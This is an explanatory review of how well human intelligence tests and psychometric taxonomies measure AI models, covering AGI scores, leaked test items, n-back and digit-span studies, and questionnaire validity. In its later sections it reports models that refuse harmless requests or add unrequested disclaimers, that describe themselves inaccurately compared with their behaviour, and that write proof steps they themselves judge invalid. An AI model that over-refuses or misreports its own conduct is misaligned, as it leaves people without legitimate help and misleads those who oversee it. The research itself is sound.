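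His checks for lasting ability don't depend on the weights. One measures whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when testing conditions change, another whether it remembers in later sessions what it has learned, and a third whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. The first is calculated as (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between the old and new scores. A system whose ten scores all fell by half would still get a perfect 1, so this index is useful only alongside the scores.

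Scores depend on the choice of domains as well as their weights. *A minimal dynamical model* reproduces McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which includes smell, touch and movement and treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities and count storage and retrieval separately. If they had merged the two, GPT-5's zero for storage would have counted for half a domain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC but gives half the total weight to a single domain, sensing and movement.

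The table shows the results of applying several of these rules to the same ten scores. The second and third rows use the published domain scores.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 27% | 57% |
| Nine equal domains, with storage and retrieval merged | 28% | 61% |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30% | 64% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 (Fourati) | 7% | 24% |
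| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

CHC gives no basis for choosing among these rules, because it classifies abilities and has no formula for how much of each makes a system generally intelligent.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Google DeepMind, lists ten "cognitive faculties" and avoids a single total score. The list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as on tests. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

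Their protocol has three stages. Researchers first give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that they can't have been in the training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, the researchers give the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

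This would provide human results on the same items under the same conditions, which most IQ scores for AI systems lack. It would also give "human-level" a clearer meaning than the AGI Score does, because the standard would be the measured performance of a defined group rather than a description of an ideal adult.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may not match half the sample in all ten at once, because people have different strengths. Someone below the median in reasoning may be well above it in social cognition. If people's scores follow normal curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is below the median in all ten, so a system just above the median in each would outperform only those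 people in every faculty. A system at the 99th percentile in each would outperform at least 90% of people in every faculty.

The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems. According to Burnell and colleagues, existing benchmarks leave large gaps, and many of the good benchmarks are public. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed in April 2026, and the organisers planned to name the winners on 1 June. Winning entries would provide tasks, but a profile also requires the human sample.

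### Whether the categories fit a model

CHC's broad abilities are groups of tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together. Psychologists put memory for words and memory for images under working memory partly because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The test scores of a system built differently from people may not group in the same way.

GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory: 2 out of 2 for text, 0 out of 2 for sound, 1 out of 4 for images and video, and 1 out of 2 for tasks that combine them. Khoja, who helped write the AGI definition, and Hiscott say that models' working memory for text is at least comparable with people's and may be far better. A teacher would have reason to keep all instructions short for a person with a low working memory score, but GPT-5's low score is no reason to keep written instructions short.

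The speed domain is even less unified. Both GPT models earned 3 points, for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and nothing on the other seven tasks, which include reaction time and moving a pointer. Speed also depends on computer hardware and network connections, so Burnell and colleagues measure it separately and don't count it as a faculty. A model's speed score may rise if a company moves it to faster chips, even if the model hasn't changed. Reasoning can lower the score, since GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

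Other weaknesses lower scores in several domains. Khoja and Hiscott attribute most of GPT-5's lost reasoning points to trouble seeing the puzzles, because top models do much better when the same puzzles come as text. Poor vision may therefore explain the 2 points GPT-5 lost on induction, the 3 it lost on visual working memory and the 6 it lost on visual processing, which make up 11 of its 43 missing points. Weighting the ten domains equally therefore doesn't give equal weight to a model's most likely weaknesses.

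Language and reasoning may be less separate in language models than in people. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do maths or play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that language models have no such clean separation. If he is right, "reading and writing" and "reasoning" could be sensible categories of tasks without being separate abilities in the model.

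Long-term memory storage also makes it hard to decide what counts as part of the system. Models score zero on it because their developers stop changing their parameters after training, so the models can't learn anything lasting from use. Products work around this by keeping earlier material in the prompt or by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as substitutes for memory, because they want to know whether a system has the narrow abilities that people have. Burnell and colleagues ask only what a system can accomplish, so they would test it together with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

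The software used to run an AI system can make a large difference to its score. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose goals and rules the system has to discover, with standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. In a taxonomy that lists memory and reasoning separately, this 37-point gain doesn't clearly belong under either heading, because the puzzles test reasoning but the software changed how much of its earlier reasoning the system could use.

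### Four roles for a taxonomy

In his July 2026 paper on benchmark inferences, Reynolds separates four roles that CHC can play in an evaluation, each of which needs its own evidence. It can organise a test's content so that the tasks aren't all of one familiar kind. It can describe how scores vary together in a group of systems. It can support interpreting a score as an ability that the system has. Finally, the resulting scores can predict something outside the test or guide a decision.

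The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) taxonomy works well as a checklist of abilities to test. Someone writing a test for AI systems from scratch in 2023 might have concentrated on knowledge and mathematics, and could easily have forgotten to test whether a model remembers the previous day's conversation. For this use, the list must be broad and the tasks under each heading must be good examples of that ability, but no evidence is needed that models resemble people.

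The second role requires data from many models, and factor analyses so far haven't found the same groups of abilities in models as in humans. Giving the tasks behind the AGI Score to a large and varied set of models would be a more direct check. If working memory is one ability in models, their scores for remembering text should correlate more strongly with their scores for remembering images than with their scores for reading. If scores instead correlate most strongly among text tasks and among image tasks, regardless of domain, grouping abilities by medium would describe models better than CHC does.

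Hendrycks and colleagues use the taxonomy in the third role when they write that models have deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery". The score of zero for storage supports this claim fairly well because it has a known cause in how the models work, but the 4 out of 10 for working memory doesn't, because it averages unlike results. Reynolds's own 2025 weights are not well supported either, since they assume that an ability central to differences among people is also central in models.

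He separately questions whether domain scores can be added, since a point may not represent the same amount of ability in every domain. GPT-5 gained 2 points for calculus and 1 for reading speed, but there is no evidence that the first represents twice as much ability as the second, even when both are put on a scale from 0 to 100. A rule such as Fourati's changes how scores offset each other but doesn't solve this problem.

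### The case for using the human list

The strongest reason to rate AI systems against human abilities is that people keep claiming human-level AI without saying what would count as human-level. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra that he thought "we're there". As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test. Under the AGI Score, a system would have to pass a published list of tasks for the same claim to hold, and anyone could check the tasks it was likely to fail.

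A list of abilities fixed in advance can also count against a claim that a system is AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied five families of AGI definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric definition didn't, because being good at many tasks doesn't make up for failing at others on the list. This helps anyone judging a company's announcement, provided they read the scores for each ability as well as the total.

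Khoja and Hiscott add that a common standard makes forecasts comparable. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Unlike most predictions about AGI, this forecast can be checked, but only if graders agree closely enough to tell a score of 94% from one of 96%.

Defenders of these taxonomies also do not need to claim that models have human abilities. Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no position on how a system produces its answers, and they expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to AI and some AI processes to have no human counterpart. They use "human-level" to mean doing as well as people on the tasks that people's abilities let them do. A system could meet that standard even if working memory and speed were not each a single ability in that system.

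This makes the comparison legitimate, but it also requires more testing. Without evidence that a model's scores on different working memory tasks correlate, a tester has to run each task. GPT-5's full marks for text, on their own, would have been consistent with any overall working memory score from 2 to 10.

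## When the same answer is reached by a different process

Google DeepMind's profiles leave open how a system arrives at its answers, but anyone inferring an ability from a score can't ignore that question. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) showed this in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, using a Perl program of about 960 lines. It averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests and scored above 100 on eight of them.

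Sanghi and Dowe's program recognised a few common types of question by their format and ran a routine for each, so a small change in the format could make it fail. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, grew by a constant factor or followed some other standard pattern. If a puzzle asked for letters that complete one word and begin another, it searched a list of 25,143 words. It had no routine for matrices, pictures and several other common types, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing on those. They also retyped most of the questions into a format the program could read.

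The average of 96 is therefore generous, and the scores behind it ranged from 59 to 112.5. But the program did solve number series reliably. People have to reason to find the rule in a series, whereas the program only checked which rule fitted from a list of likely ones that its programmers had given it.

### Why the process is evidence

A response process is the steps a test taker goes through to reach an answer. Messick counted it among the evidence for or against an interpretation of a score. A matrix item indicates reasoning in people because few can solve it any other way. This depends on the people as well as the item, since the same item would measure how well they could look things up if everyone had a list of the answers.

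Psychologists can study how people reach an answer by asking them to think aloud or by recording their eye movements. After studying some people, they can usually assume that others work in a similar way, but a program may work differently.

In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) concluded from the Perl program that IQ tests have become specialised for humans. Over more than a century, test makers refined the tests on people and took for granted the abilities that nearly all people have. Number series are a good indicator of the general factor in people, yet a third-year student's project could solve them. Reading distorted letters is presumably a poor indicator, since people do it without thinking, but it was hard for the computers of the time.

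Testers could respond by keeping only the items that machines fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a test to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The test would separate people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and its makers would have to replace the items every year or so.

The Perl program shows that a process nobody would call intelligent can score near 100, so the score alone can't establish whether a system is intelligent. This doesn't mean that language models use tricks. They are very different from the Perl program, since they can attempt almost any question and nobody wrote a routine for each type.

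### Leaked questions and practice

The simplest way for a model to answer correctly without working out the answer is to remember it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) looked for signs of this in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. It used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, so the results aren't direct evidence about IQ items.

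They first searched the web for 513 questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained much of the question's wording as well as the correct answer. This shows that models could have seen those questions in training, but not that they learned the answers.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions without changing the knowledge they required. In one version, it replaced the names of important people or things with descriptions. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 54.5% on this version. Accuracy fell by 14.6 points for both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B, while GPT-4o's did not fall.

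Memorised wording would explain the drop, but so would rewritten questions that are harder to understand. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it had worded itself. Testing people on both versions would have helped separate these explanations. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

The third experiment hid part of a question and had the models fill it in. They reproduced a hidden wrong option word for word 14% of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had seen it. They also restored a missing word in 47% of questions, but a well-read person could often do that from the context. Reddy and Karmakar combine these results with partial matches and conclude that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorisation, which is probably an overestimate.

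Even a moderate leak of test answers can raise a model's IQ score considerably. Suppose a model can solve 18 of the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles by reasoning, which gives an IQ of 100, and each additional correct answer adds three points. If it has also memorised the answers to ten puzzles chosen at random, it gets those ten right and solves on average 18/35 of the other 25, for a total of about 22.9. Its score rises to about 115, although it reasons no better.

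A person who retakes an intelligence test usually scores a few IQ points higher without having become that much more intelligent. They know what the puzzles look like and which rules to try first, and they may remember a few answers. Psychologists can limit this effect by waiting before a retest or using a second version, and they can ask people whether they have taken the test before.

For models, the effect can be much larger and harder to detect. A person who saw 35 puzzles last year has probably forgotten most of the answers, while a model may have been trained on many websites that contain the same puzzles and their solutions. Developers can also train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. This makes the test puzzles less novel, though it isn't cheating in the way that memorising answers is.

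### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new puzzle by a rule its designer didn't intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received them as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. The models also had to state the rule they had found.

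OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it could run its own code and 77.1% when it couldn't, compared with 73% for people. But when the researchers read the rules behind the correct answers, they found that about 27% of o3's rules were wrong or unrelated to the intended concept when it could run code, compared with about 7% of people's rules.

One puzzle showed several shapes in a column, and the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for the colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers and chose the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

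A stated rule might not be the one the model used, but the answer grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The comparison with people is less certain, because the rules for about 19% of their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points.

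People also could not use the colour numbers, because they never saw them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from text. But they argue that others had treated high scores on the text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that this interpretation was wrong for more than a quarter of o3's correct answers.

### Scores that are too low

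Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a test taker does, from competence, the underlying ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction, because either can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. For example, a good mathematician may fail a math exam written in a language she can't read.

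The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in judging language models. One is to treat every failure as a lack of competence, even though something incidental may have caused it. The other is to dismiss a successful strategy only because people don't use it. Avoiding both requires finding out why a model failed as well as how it succeeded.

Models often fail tests given as images for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, it produced the correct grid for 29.2% of them, even with code to help it analyse the images, but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the correct grid for 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models had often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer, sometimes because they misjudged the size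 of the grid. Newer models read images much better, but it would still be useful to check whether a model can state the rule when it gets a low score on a picture test.

Converting a test to text changes it for people as well. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, nine people solved about 43% of matrix puzzles made of letters and symbols. In earlier research, people solved 81% of a set of picture matrices. The puzzles weren't the same, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester can't assume that the text version is easier for everyone or measures the same ability.

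The answer format also affects scores. On the same 200 text matrices, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56.0% right when it chose from eight options and 38.5% when it had to write the answer itself, while GPT-5 got 54.0% with the options and 60.5% without them. The format changed which model scored higher, so a ranking based on either format alone would be misleading. Some models also did better on the multiple-choice version with step-by-step reasoning turned off, possibly because the wrong options distracted them when they reasoned at length.

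### The dispute over n-back

In an n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. The 1-back version is easy, but 3-back is hard for most people because they have to keep updating the letters they hold in mind. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2023) reported that ChatGPT also got worse as n rose, and called its limit "strikingly similar to that of humans".

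In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that some models were doing a different task. They had each model name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one. The weakest models named the right letter every time in 1-back but at most 22% of the time in 2-back and 3-back. Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest of all, kept naming the previous letter, so it was still doing 1-back. Even with corrections after each answer, it couldn't get two in a row right.

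Gemma 2 27B started with the correct task and drifted towards an easier one, 1-back. When researchers inserted 1-back mistakes into its earlier answers, it became more likely to continue with 1-back. GPT-3.5, the model in the original study, performed at a similar level. If a person made such mistakes, a psychologist would explain the instructions again before drawing conclusions about the person's memory.

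Llama 3.1 70B understood the task and named the right letter 99% of the time in 2-back. In 10-back it named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% after seeing worked examples of every version from 1-back to 10-back. Its accuracy at judging whether the letters matched was higher, at 72% without the examples and 85% with them, but that measure is misleading because only eight of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would get 67%.

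Misunderstanding the task can't fully explain this gradual decline. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and all of them got worse as n increased. Their answers fitted a different n better than the correct one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models. The prompts always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes couldn't lead it to do a different task.

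Most errors involved lures, which are letters that match one at a position near the correct one. In 2-back, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of the lures next to the target position and 4% of other non-matching letters. People also make this kind of mistake.

Gong then examined the models' internal calculations. When a model missed a true match, the parts most important for the task had usually given at least as much weight to the correct earlier letter as to its neighbours. Making those parts focus more sharply barely helped, but partly erasing the identities of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons. The models had found the right letter, but information about other letters interfered with the decision. Some theories explain the limits of human working memory by similar interference.

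Hu and Lewis were right that some models had misunderstood the task, and Gong has good evidence of a real limit in small and medium-sized models that understood it. That limit may not be one of working memory, though, because a person has to hold the earlier letters in mind, while a model has the whole sequence in its input.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that n-back tests don't distinguish keeping information in mind from retrieving it from the text. To test whether models can keep information in mind, they told them to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate trials, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. A model that had chosen a number and answered honestly would say yes to one of the ten questions on average, so the probabilities of a yes should add up to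 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05, because these models almost always said no, whichever number the researchers asked about.

A model with a strong habit of saying no could produce this result even if it had chosen a number, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. But unlike n-back, the experiment at least requires a model to keep track of an answer that never appears in the text.

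### What digit span measures in a model

The difference is clearest on Digit Span. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) showed digits one at a time to American adults, who could repeat an average of 6.88 in order. All nine models in the study, from a small Llama 3 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made no errors on strings of up to 20 digits, the longest tested.

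Models also have little trouble with longer strings. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that six older open models made almost no errors at 50 digits. According to *SepSeq* (2026), a medium-sized Qwen3 model repeated every sequence of up to 256 numbers correctly, but only 14% of those with 257 to 512. The strongest models can probably copy thousands of random digits.

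Converting a model's digit span of 256 to an IQ gives an absurd result. If people average seven digits with a standard deviation of 1.5, that span is 166 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 2,590. The arithmetic is correct, but the model could look back at the digits before it wrote each one, while the people had to remember them. A person who could see the list could also copy 256 digits.

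The mistakes also suggest that the models are copying rather than remembering. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random letters almost perfectly but often write too many or too few copies of a letter that repeats many times. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings with many repeated sections to copy. Some were only a few hundred tokens long, yet all three models made mistakes on a substantial share of them, and they made more mistakes as repetition increased.

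Both papers suggest that a model finds its place by matching the last few characters it wrote with the same characters in the original. In a random string, those characters usually occur only once. In a long row of sevens, every position looks the same, so the model loses its place. Repetition helps a person's memory, however, because "forty sevens" is much easier to remember than forty random digits.

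For a model, this task measures accurate copying, not short-term memory. The result is useful if the model has to transfer account numbers between documents. But models' high working memory scores on the WAIS-IV come partly from this task, so they don't show that the models have excellent memories in the human sense.

Repeating digits backwards keeps more of the original test than repeating them forwards, because the test taker also has to reorder them. People manage about five digits, while the smaller models in the study by de Langis and colleagues became less accurate after 15 to 20. The backward version is harder for both people and models, but possibly for different reasons, since a model that copies by matching the preceding characters can't use that method in reverse.

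Testers can instead give people the same access to earlier information that models have. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* used a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already emptied. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a written record of their moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. GPT-5, which always had the record, scored 0.63 in one version with only pictures and 0.99 when text accompanied them. The researchers conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have, but GPT-5's near-perfect score with text suggests it struggled mainly to read the pictures.

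Researchers can also impose a human limit on a model. Wang and colleagues made models summarise what they had read in four short notes and answer from the notes alone. The models' scores became much closer to people's, but the models didn't always forget the same things as people. So even a model with a normal human digit span might have reached it by a different process from the one people use.

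### Whether process matters if the answers stay correct

One could argue that a model's process is irrelevant if it keeps getting the right answers on new puzzles, reworded questions and unfamiliar formats. People use calculators even though calculators multiply differently from a person. On this view, objecting to the model's process is the second bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

Changing the numbers that represent colours in a puzzle shouldn't matter to a solver who has understood the rule. But Beger and colleagues report preliminary evidence that models have adapted too closely to the usual numbers in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the best-known puzzles of this kind.

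In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to solve by the same rule. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. But every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

The models may still have known the rule in the other puzzles. A solver who knows the rule but slips on 5% of grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Correct answers clustered by puzzle more than they would by chance. If Qwen3.5-27B had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would complete only about 1% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations group puzzles by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object, even when the rules differ considerably. That is some evidence of real abstraction, though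 the groups differ from the concepts the puzzles were meant to test.

If a system's answers stay correct on new and altered items, the claim about its performance is safe, because a strange method doesn't make the answers less correct. The exception is a task where the reasoning is part of the product, such as a mathematical proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) notes that o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a mathematics competition that counts only final answers. On the paper's own tests, which check every step, o4-mini was usually in the bottom half of 24 models. Models also often wrote proof steps that they rejected as invalid when shown those steps separately.

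The prediction claim has partial support. Success on altered items is a good reason to expect success on other items with similar alterations, but that range of items may be narrow, as the Perl program shows. The program could have correctly continued any number of new arithmetic series, but it would have failed a simple question about which of three people is tallest. A tester who knew how it worked could have predicted that failure without trying the question.

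Correct answers alone don't show that a model has the same trait a test measures in people, and how much more evidence is needed depends on the trait. Fluid reasoning means finding rules in novel situations, so if a model did this reliably, there would be good reason to credit it with some form of fluid reasoning, even if it worked differently from a person. The tester would still need evidence of measurement invariance to say that the model had as much of it as a person with the same score. Short-term memory means holding information that is no longer available, so a model that can reread the digits during a digit-span test hasn't shown that it can do this, however many it repeats.

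## Predicting performance outside the test, and scales built for AI systems

An employer who wants GPT-5.6 to do a job needs to know whether a model that scores 136 on matrix puzzles will do the work well, but may not care whether it reasons the way people do. Psychologists have long studied whether ability tests predict people's job performance, and they still disagree about how much the tests predict.

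### What ability tests predict in people

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. Cognitive ability correlated with job performance at 0.16 on average, or 0.22 after two corrections. One correction allows for noise in the measures of performance, which are often supervisors' ratings. The other is needed because employers can rate only the people they hired. If they hired on test scores, the low scorers are missing, which makes the correlation lower than it would be among all applicants.

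For many years, the standard figure for the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues reworked the twentieth-century evidence and got 0.31. Suppose an applicant scores 2.4 standard deviations above the average applicant, which is as far as an IQ of 136 is above the general average. With a correlation of 0.51, we would expect the applicant's job performance to be 2.4 × 0.51, or 1.2, standard deviations above average, which is about the 89th percentile. With a correlation of 0.22, we would expect the 70th percentile.

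Much of the dispute is about the correction for missing low scorers. Sackett and colleagues think employers in these studies had rarely selected workers with a similar test, so earlier reviewers corrected too much. Critics answer that employers have long used ability in hiring. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) also questions whether supervisors' ratings are a good measure of performance, and argues that ability matters largely because it helps people acquire job knowledge. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, from SIOP, the American society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests do.

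Even if the 0.51 correlation were right, the employer couldn't apply it to GPT-5.6, because it describes differences among people and part of what produces it may be missing in models. More able bookkeepers learn a new firm's accounts faster, whereas a model with fixed parameters learns nothing lasting from the job, even if it already knows more accounting than any applicant. Hiring tests also don't need to cover many abilities that bookkeepers share, such as remembering what the boss said yesterday, but a model may lack them.

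*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, splits the inference from a test score into two steps, first to what the test measures and then to what we care about. Researchers can check both steps together by comparing scores with outcomes, for models as well as for people. The clearest attempts with models so far have used questionnaires.

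### Questionnaires and behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and morality. They then gave the models tasks that might reveal the same attitudes. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypical words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

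The questionnaires were moderately reliable. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as 150 Americans did, and replacing a colon with a question mark usually changed at most a quarter of the answers. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. With the options reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

The questionnaires also correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). This agreement wasn't enough to show that the tests worked, because the scores had weak positive or negative correlations with what the models did. On sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism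 score, but its letters for women contained many words about warmth and kindness.

Jung and colleagues compared scores with behaviour for only 16 models, after excluding one that didn't follow the task instructions well enough. With so few models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty. The weaker negative correlations may therefore be due to chance, but a strong positive link between scores and behaviour is unlikely. The study also used only one task for each attitude, and a count of warm words is a narrow measure of sexism. The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't.

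The human questionnaires might have covered the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in June 2026, Contreras tested this explanation with 300 new items about what chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales, each with an internal consistency of at least 0.93: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

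For comparison, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models rated all of them. The human and AI raters agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was only 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low figure, since it would still have allowed correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78.

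People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, but the models' self-ratings correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating was slightly less guarded than average, while people found it much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, although with 25 models the margin of error includes zero. Models that rated themselves as wordy didn't reliably write more words (a correlation of 0.12).

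The choice of raters also mattered. The models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI raters' scores and at 0.18 with human raters' scores. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI raters would have thought this scale worked. The difference between the correlations was barely significant, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it is a reason to include human raters.

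Twenty prompts with single replies are a small sample of behaviour, and longer conversations might give different results. Still, Contreras has ruled out the simplest explanation for the earlier failures, which was that questionnaires written for humans contain items about things like parties and feelings.

### Ability tests, exams and work

Ability tests have an advantage over questionnaires because they require a model to solve problems rather than describe itself. A model's questionnaire answers can describe it as cautious even if it doesn't act cautiously. The questionnaire results are therefore weak evidence against the validity of ability scores.

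High exam scores have not guaranteed good performance on realistic tasks. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) report that by late 2024, leading models scored around 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and over 80% on some graduate and professional exams. Models later reached 85–88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with about 70% for experts in the field. The paper contrasts these scores with evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, where the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance.

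These results are old by the standards of AI, and current agents are much better. The tests also used different human comparison groups. But the gap makes sense, because accountancy exams, for example, don't test whether someone can open the right file and notice that a page is missing. A person who passes the exam can almost certainly do both, so there is no need to test for it, but an AI system that passes may not be able to.

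Exam scores could rank models correctly even if they exaggerate what each one can do. In Zhu's data, a plain average of a model's other scores predicted its results on benchmarks of professional work and tool use fairly well. An employer could reasonably use such scores to decide which models to try first. But a ranking isn't enough to decide how many accountants to replace, because that requires a forecast of how well a model would perform.

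### A benchmark with models as the norm group

Human tests also have too few hard items for the best models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, which has 428 new items in nine subtests modelled on the Wechsler test. In the four working memory subtests, a model chooses the option that correctly repeats or reorders a sequence. The sequences grow from 2 to 1,600 elements.

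Despite its name, the AIQ compares models with a reference model instead of producing an IQ with a mean of 100. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference and estimated how much better each later Gemini model did, after adjusting for the difficulty of the subtests and items. The odds of a correct answer were 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a typical item, that raises the probability of a correct answer from about 64% to 99%.

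The test is already becoming too easy. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every working memory item right. Vocabulary makes up 184 of the 428 items, and even Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 96% of the vocabulary items correctly. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect to need harder items and new reference models. Changing the reference models would change a model's relative score even if the model stayed the same, much as new norms change a person's IQ score.

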